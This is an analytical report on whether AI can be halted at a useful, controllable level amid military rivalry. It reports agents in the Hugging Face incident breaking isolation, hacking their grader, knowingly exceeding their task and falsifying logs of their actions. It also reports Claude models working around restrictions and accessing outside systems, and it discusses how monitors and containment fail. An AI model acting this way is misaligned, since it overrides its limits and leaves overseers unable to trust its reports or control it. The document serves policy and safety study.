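# Stopping AI at a useful, controllable level, and the military pull toward an arms race

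## The question and the argument in five steps

Some proposals call for developers to make artificial intelligence (AI) more capable up to some point and then stop. Supporters hope for AI that does a great deal of valuable work while people can still direct it, correct it and shut it down. They want to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The most serious objection is that a state that stops may face a military rival that has not.

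Slowing or limiting AI became a practical political question in 2026. In July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading AI companies asked the US government to help pace the AI race, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. In their letter, they asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and rules that would bind every company at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and argued for a slower pace instead, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

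### How AI systems are made and run

Developers build today's leading AI systems by deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following handwritten rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages. The program is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. When the network makes an error on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt. In pre-training, developers repeat this over billions or trillions of pieces of text, images and sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't.

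Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes chips too. Developers have found that a model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer and works through intermediate steps before it answers. "Compute" refers to the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, and specialists often measure it in operations (FLOP). Compute matters to anyone who wants to limit AI because governments can find and count data centres far more easily than they can track ideas.

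A specialised system does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. A general-purpose system can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, and the same model may serve a hospital, a bank or an army. Many developers add software that lets the model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and call the result an agent. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones.

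By late 2026 the best models did work that until recently only specialists could do. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's own software, and that engineers there shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described the mathematical world as in disarray. Agents could also do serious harm without being told to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, recounts an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded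 them. But as Bengio and colleagues had noted in February, systems that excelled at hard problems still failed at some simple ones.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be well beyond that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. The fastest route there would be recursive self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the building of still better AI. Scientific American describes this as the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors with little human input.

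Writing code is only part of that loop. *RSI Is the New AGI* summarises three scenarios from Anthropic, in which AI remains weaker than the best human engineers, speeds up engineering while people keep charge of research, or becomes able to improve itself. Anthropic judged the second the most likely, and many observers stressed that an agent that carries out an engineer's requests is far from a system that runs a research programme. By September Amodei wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since the summer. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. The dispute matters for stopping because a fully closed loop would leave little time between a useful system and one beyond control, and could turn a lead of months into a very large one.

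### Stall, halt and slowdown

A stall, meaning a lasting slowdown that nobody chose, could keep AI below superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off before 2030, for example because data or energy runs short, but they also consider continued or much faster progress plausible. A stall would need no treaty or inspectors, but nobody would choose the level at which it happened, so that level might be too low to be useful or too high to be safe.

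In a deliberate halt at a capability ceiling, by contrast, developers agree not to exceed a certain level of ability, or governments compel them not to. Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The moratorium would last until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. Before the halt, they want an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop AI development if it decided to.

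Under deliberate slowing, AI development never stops. Amodei writes in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting", and estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety work. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants a much longer delay. Its plan, which appeared in Axios' *First look*, is to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified US–Chinese slowdown. Lifland (2026), one of its researchers, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a slowdown in the US alone would not be enough, because very low risk would take many years of slowing, much longer than the American lead over China.

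OpenAI's proposal falls between a halt and a slowdown. Altman wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, but in a statement Landymore quotes, he said the limits can rise as human abilities and confidence in safety grow. The limits would cap AI at any given time, but over a decade they may amount to a slowdown, depending on who decides when to raise them and on what evidence.

These options require very different things of rivals. A slowdown of a year or two requires cooperation for only that long, though a country with a long enough lead might manage it alone. A halt requires everyone capable of building superintelligence to hold back for as long as the danger lasts, so it is by far the hardest of the three to defend.

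### The case for stopping

The case for stopping AI at a useful, controllable level depends on five premises. If any of them is false, developers and governments either cannot set that limit or cannot expect it to last.

1. A level of AI exists that is both useful and controllable, and people can specify it. Usefulness is the easier half, given what models already do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were well short of superintelligence, so the controllable level may lie below some systems that companies have already built. Specifying it is awkward too, because abilities are uneven. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a modest test score may conceal a dangerous ability.

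2. For states, the military gain from going further does not outweigh the danger. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the result. The premise is compatible with a large military gain. What matters is how the governments that would have to forgo it weigh that gain against the dangers.

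3. States and companies would sooner hold back together than race. For states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make the case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Among companies, the July letter is some evidence of a wish for shared restraint, though its signatories were employees, who do not set their companies' strategy.

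4. The limit keeps its meaning as chips and methods improve. Suppose a treaty caps the compute for training a model. If better methods later produce the same ability from half the compute, the cap permits what it once forbade. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and a cap on pre-training alone would miss both. A halt may also build up an overhang, unused potential in chips or known methods that would make progress very fast once the halt ended.

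5. The parties can see cheating and answer it in time. They need verification, the means by which each checks that the others comply. They also need a long enough response window, the time a state has to detect and answer a rival's breakout (a secret or sudden advance past the limit) before the rival's lead matters. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, would confine an agreement to frontier general-purpose projects, which need the very largest data centres and so stand out from civilian AI. They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or make do with much less compute.

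### Three models of rivalry

Disputes about whether rivals would hold back draw on three ideas from game theory and the study of international relations.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Two petrol stations on the same corner face this dilemma if each earns more by cutting its price, whatever the other charges, but both earn less when both cut their prices than when neither does.

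In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but races if it expects the other to race. Savers at a sound bank face the same dilemma. They are content to leave their money there while others do, but rush to withdraw it if they expect a run.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Similarly, a householder who buys a fierce dog to deter burglars may frighten the neighbours into buying a fiercer one.

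The premise that rivals would prefer to hold back together therefore requires more than a shared dislike of racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides dislike racing but race anyway, because each would do best by racing while the other held back. A halt is stable without outside punishment only if each side prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence meets this condition, because a state that built it would risk war and losing control of the system. Even then, a security dilemma can undo the restraint, since a new data centre that one government regards as a precaution may convince the other that the race has begun.

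### The argument from military competition

The opposing argument starts from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to disarm or dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, writes of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." The argument usually involves overcoming nuclear deterrence, which relies on an attacker expecting retaliation. A superintelligent system might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile, so its owner would have much less to fear from striking first. If recursive self-improvement made the last stage of progress very fast, rivals would have no time to catch up.

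The rest of the argument assumes only that a government is cautious. A needless race wastes money and adds danger, but coming second might permanently end a state's independence. A government also cannot easily verify that a rival has stopped, because AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles. It may therefore race even if it takes the danger of losing control seriously. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control, it will build, at a risk to all of humanity. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the choice, but only if the United States trusted it.

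A slowdown may also pass the lead to whoever ignores it. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a pause, but it granted in June that a slowdown in which the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*). Amodei likewise insists in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Some American institutions already reason this way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, but an advocate of racing can accept this and still argue that China might change course after the United States had stopped.

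The fear that China would soon overtake a slower United States may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six to seven months behind and argues that much of its developers' speed comes from following American developers closely, so they would slow somewhat if the Americans did. This is reassuring about a temporary slowdown but much less so about a permanent American halt, because Chinese developers could continue at their own pace and would eventually pass the level at which the United States stopped.

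Someone can make the military argument and still accept that a useful, controllable level exists. The argument is mainly against the premise that the danger outweighs the gain, because the gain is safety from domination by someone else. It is also against the premise that states would rather hold back together. In the stronger version, a state would race even if its rival held back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In a milder version, both sides would like to stop but neither trusts the other enough to do so. The argument also challenges the premise about cheating, since a fast final advance could be over before anyone could respond. Better chips and methods shrink the project that a cheat would have to hide, so the argument also gets stronger if the limit loses its meaning over time.

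## Is there a level of AI that is useful and still controllable?

People who want to stop AI short of superintelligence disagree about where to stop. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would let developers build almost anything except systems that combine three particular properties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would hold AI close to its level of late 2025. The AI Futures Project would let AI reach the level of the best human experts, hold it there for about five years, and then let it advance further.

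### Where the three proposals draw the line

Aguirre defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks or take consequential actions with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers never trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is expert, but both are narrow. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 was general but, in Aguirre's classification, neither autonomous nor expert. Aguirre uses the term "tool AI" for AI that stays outside the overlap and under human control.

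The more of the three properties a system has, the stricter the scheme's rules are. Developers may freely train a system with only one. For a system with two, they must register the training. Before release they must also pass independent audits and submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level. For a system with all three, they need a government's approval before training starts, and the finished system must have an off-switch that nobody can remove.

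Aguirre would back these rules with caps on compute. No one could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) to train a model, or run one faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until an international agreement lifted the caps. By his rough conversion, the running cap corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that speed would reach the training cap in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. Aguirre intends the caps to rule out superintelligence. He concedes that limits this high are unlikely to prevent AGI, and relies on licences and legal liability for that.

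Scher and colleagues base their limit on training compute alone and set it a thousand times lower. They would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and supervision to train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train without restriction below 10²². They could keep using existing models, but could no longer train new ones with as much compute as some models that anyone could download in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

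The MIRI draft also bans research into better training algorithms. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute that developers need to reach a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 while staying under the ban's compute limit within two years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets its limit by ability instead. It is a year-by-year scenario, published as a recommendation and not a forecast, and it calls the recommended course Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, without which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. From 2030, companies train stronger models in data centres that both countries audit, under a ceiling that the two governments raise together. Development pauses around 2035 and resumes in 2040. The pause comes at what Rodriguez and Cox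 call "top-expert-dominating AI" in their summary of a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

The leading models have improved since Aguirre and the MIRI researchers wrote. By late 2026 they carry out long tasks on their own, work across many fields and match experts in a good number of them, so they arguably have all three of Aguirre's properties. A government that adopted his scheme now would have to license products already on sale. MIRI's ban on new training would leave much stronger models in use than the researchers had in mind. Of the proposed limits, only Plan A's final ceiling is still above what current models can do.

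### What people would keep and give up

Even the strictest of these limits would leave people with a lot of useful AI. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that AI frozen at its present level would still transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would keep existing models running and exempt narrow applications, such as self-driving cars, from its research ban. They acknowledge that the treaty would forgo the benefits of stronger AI, give up the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, expose some secrets through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They would accept these downsides for decades if necessary.

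Aguirre expects us to lose "surprisingly little" from holding off on AGI. Scientists could still use superhuman tools in their own fields, and companies could work on improving and specialising smaller systems. He accepts that cures for many diseases would come later and calls this a real loss. He still favours waiting, because people can build AGI later if they find a safe way, but they could not undo a catastrophe. This argument is strong for a delay of a few years but weaker for one of several decades, because many people who are ill now would not live to benefit.

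Plan A gives up the least usefulness. Rodriguez and Cox cite growth in economic output of about 85% by 2032–33 in the scenario, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a yearly payment to every citizen that starts at $25,000 in 2033. Both figures are projections by Plan A's authors for an economy in which millions or billions of expert-level AIs do most office work. The wealth comes from the kind of system Aguirre wants nobody to build, so Plan A's extra usefulness is worth having only if people can control AI at that level.

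### Why Plan A's authors reject a lasting halt

The AI Futures Project also considered an immediate halt that might last for decades, which it calls Plan S. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten that the authors prefer to continue AI development mainly because they worry the treaty would collapse before anyone had made use of the time. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

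Cheating also gets more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. The paper estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A state that hid the other 1.5% and trained a military AI on them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but a long halt would give it that time. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms might let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI. Alexander adds that nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible throughout a halt, and that advanced AI might help prevent them.

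The plan also calls for using AI during the pause, in the hope that vast numbers of expert-level systems can solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, much faster than human researchers could. Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones that could solve it would be more dangerous to build. The plan also requires either that the AIs sincerely want to help or that people can get honest work from them if they don't. They doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

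Those who proposed Plan A acknowledge its weaknesses. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That risk is a reason not to rely on a thirty-year halt, but it also counts against Plan A, which needs the deal to last from 2029 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, he granted that Plan S "might even be better".

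Much of the disagreement is about which safeguard would fail first. Someone who expects the treaty to break down within ten years has reason to spend that time building better AI under supervision, but anyone who doubts that a data centre could contain an expert-level AI has reason to stop sooner, even if the halt might end badly.

### Uneven abilities

AI abilities do not rise together, so a ceiling at the level of top human experts cannot be set on a single scale. Aguirre asks which humans "human-level AI" refers to, and at which tasks. Models in early 2025 could already converse in dozens of languages and read a book in seconds, but they were weak at long-range planning. If developers stop only when the weakest ability reaches expert level, the strongest will be far beyond it, but stopping at the first dangerous ability means giving up useful progress in everything else. Even a system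 with exactly human skills would differ from a human expert, because its owner could run it faster and make thousands of copies.

Advocates can reply by setting a separate limit for each ability. Aguirre's three properties are a step in that direction, and he would also put an AI with expert knowledge of virology in a stricter class, even if it were narrow and passive. The ceiling would then be a list of abilities that no system may have. This is less elegant than a single level, but it is usable as law.

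Such a list depends on good tests. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned other developers in November that seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, can change the results of safety tests. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, the limit should be low enough to leave a wide margin. The objection is therefore stronger against Plan A than against a near-freeze. Officials under Plan A would have to keep raising the limit and judge each time whether the next step was safe, while those enforcing a near-freeze would mostly have to count chips.

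### Compute as a stand-in for ability

Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy for ability. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and accepts that a cap on compute would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

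Models of similar size can also behave very differently, and a limit on size would treat them alike. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes July's attack on Hugging Face mainly to an unreleased research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a much smaller part. It traces some of the research model's conduct to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating.

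Advocates of compute limits have tried to close some of these gaps. Aguirre counts all the computation behind an answer, so the total for a small model trained on a large model's output includes the large model's computation. His cap on the computation used to run a model also restricts models that gain ability by computing for longer. Scher and colleagues rely on their research ban to stop algorithms from improving.

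When a reader of Plan A urged restrictions on publishing new algorithms, Kokotajlo answered that limits on what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Compute limits can usefully hold back the largest projects for some years. But a system under the limit may still be hard to control, so regulators would have to establish separately whether it is controllable.

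### Why tools become agents

One problem for the tool AI proposal is that users have reason to prefer agents. A tool that drafts an email leaves a person to read and send it, while an agent sends the email and deals with the reply. The agent is worth more because it saves more time. Turning a tool into an agent often takes little work, and Aguirre admits that it may be hard to create a very capable, general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

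Competition adds to the pressure. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions, and a military commander facing an enemy who does the same. Each gets good advice from AI so often that they eventually do little more than approve it. People can lose control this way even if no system disobeys an order.

Aguirre replies that developers could train models to plan poorly over long periods or to avoid questions about what to do, and that the law could make agents less profitable. Under this proposal, the developer of a system that is capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, meaning that it would pay for harm even if nobody proved it at fault. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, but a system counts as passive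 only if it remains passive after modest modification.

Aguirre wants guarantees for the autonomy that remains. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tool AI in the essay Keep The Future Human, describes a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that people can always shut the system down. Researchers can already prove such properties for short programs, and Aguirre expects AI to help them with longer ones. AI's recent successes in mathematics make that hope more realistic than it was in 2025. But someone must still state exactly what the program may never do, which is difficult for a system that writes its own plans.

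Liability might restrain companies that have money to lose and whose victims can trace the harm, but it is a much weaker restraint on a government's own agencies. Aguirre's test for autonomy covers any system that someone could easily make autonomous, so almost every strong general model has all three properties, even if its developer sells it as a chatbot. That leaves mainly narrow experts and weaker generalists in the tool category. These are valuable, but they are not behind most of the recent excitement about AI.

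### AI that can do expert research

A system that could do research as well as top experts could also work on AI itself, and perhaps on ways around its own restrictions. Scher and colleagues want to halt before that point because, as long as no existing model is dangerous, a treaty needs to control only the training of new ones. Once a trained model could substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would mean more intrusive inspection.

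That point may already have arrived. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI, but cautioned that it might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

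Aguirre says a human-level agent might be manageable, since society more or less manages billions of intelligent people. But he expects competition and AI's ability to improve itself to push it past that level quickly. Plan A would try to hold AI at that level with physical and digital barriers. Data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor each model's actions and written reasoning, and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Teams would test the defences continually. Plan A acknowledges that none of this would hold a superintelligence.

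### How well people controlled AI in 2026

The failure of AI control with the fullest public record is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tests of hacking skill, some of which turned out to be impossible, and meant each agent to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the program that scored their tests worked. Agents went ahead after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

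OpenAI's staff were slow to catch the problem. One team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who later handled a related security incident did not realise how significant these signs were. The attack on Hugging Face began around 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the agents' activity came on 19 July.

The incident weakens the case for relying on isolation and monitoring, two of Plan A's main protections. The agents got past a leading developer's barriers without any evident aim beyond passing a test. However, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and Plan A's data centres would be far more secure. The agents also made mistakes that a stronger system might avoid. Many already had the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it.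 It is unclear to what extent better training would remove the tendency to cheat. METR's evidence is also limited because its investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the logs.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In October, it described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that month that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Haiku is Anthropic's line of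 small models, so a cap on the largest systems would not have prevented that incident.

Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company reviewed recent internal tests and found that models had exploited badly configured test environments, but it found no case in which a model had broken through a working barrier to reach unauthorized outside systems.

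People disagree about how to interpret such cases. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. If misconfiguration is the main cause, careful engineering could make systems at the present level controllable. But if training also makes models inclined to get around restrictions, each new generation will test its barriers more skilfully, and engineers will have to find every gap before the models do.

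In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and lacked confidence that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

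This is reasonable evidence that people can live with AI at about the level of July 2026, despite some serious accidents. It gives much less support to a ceiling at expert level, because the protection comes from AI's limited ability and would disappear as AI approached that level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its uncertainties that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, the last controllable model and the first uncontrollable one could be a single training run apart, and developers might not learn which they had built until they were already using it.

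## If progress stalls without anyone stopping it

A capability ceiling would be much easier to hold if stronger AI cost too much to build or nobody knew how to build it. Most evidence from 2026 suggests that progress is speeding up, but several of the things driving it cannot keep growing at their recent rates.

### What could cause a stall

Developers need chips to train models, test new ideas and run finished models for longer on a problem. If factories cannot make enough chips, developers run fewer experiments and wait longer between large training runs. A shortage of one component is enough to cause this. *Data Insights*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, attributes the limits on chip production in 2025 to advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not to the supply of processors themselves. Advanced packaging joins the parts of a chip into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory supplies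 the processor with data.

Data centres also need electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. A company that has chips but no grid connection must leave them idle or spread them over more sites. Money could run short too. In June Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or spend their reserves, so a loss of investor confidence could slow AI even if the research was going well.

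Good training data is finite as well. Once a model has learned from most of the high-quality text on the internet, a larger model has little new text to learn from. Research may also have diminishing returns. If researchers find the easy improvements first, each later one takes more people and experiments, so progress slows unless the effort keeps growing.

Reinforcement learning depends on rewarding good results, so it is hard to improve AI at tasks where nobody can quickly check which results are good. A computer can reward a working program or a valid proof within seconds. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was promising, and people may still disagree then. AI could therefore keep getting better at programming while its judgement barely improved.

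A stall in one of these inputs need not stall AI as a whole. OpenAI recently published a measure of how well its models predict text they have not seen, which is what pre-training teaches them to do. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that period, mostly through post-training and longer reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the flat stretch is real, anyone who judged AI by pre-training alone in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled.

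### Growth in computing power

The best evidence of a slowdown comes from chip sales. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Chip companies seldom publish how many of each model they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. According to its methodology, it starts with a company's revenue, divides that revenue among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and applies estimated prices. It then converts the chips into a common unit, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Where it has only yearly or half-yearly figures, it assumes steady sales within the period. Epoch AI calls this simple but slightly imperfect. The estimates are good enough to distinguish sixfold growth from 2.5-fold growth, but not to detect a small change from one quarter to the next.

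Growth of 2.5-fold a year is still very fast. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months and grows about 39-fold in four years. The year 2023 was also unusual, because companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

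The leading developers can also grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. In November it estimated that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These companies can outgrow the chip industry only until they use most of the world's AI chips, after which their growth must fall to the industry's rate.

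In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether compute, power and data could keep growing on trend until 2030, and judged that the industry could probably overcome each bottleneck. If so, physical limits are more likely to slow AI this decade than to stop it, though investors could still refuse to pay for the growth.

### The length of task AI can complete

The best-known evidence against a stall comes from METR, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They fitted a curve relating the time a task took people to a model's chance of completing it. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

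The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An employer could not necessarily hand such a model any 27-hour job, because it fails half the time even on METR's tasks of that length, and Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that those tasks are unlike real work. In the original collection, a computer scored every task, none involved other AI agents, and very few penalized mistakes.

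The growth rate seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for error in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

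Using figures from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes real tasks 80% of the time only if they would take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of task AI could reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

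OpenAI's agents are still improving rapidly, according to the company's own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

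These figures suggest that the horizon for real research at OpenAI is around a tenth of what METR measured. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real research would trail by about a year. If Naam is right that it grows more slowly, the gap will widen. But neither set of figures looks like a stall.

### Whether AI can keep its own progress going

AI could postpone a stall by doing more of the research itself. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was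 very uncertain.

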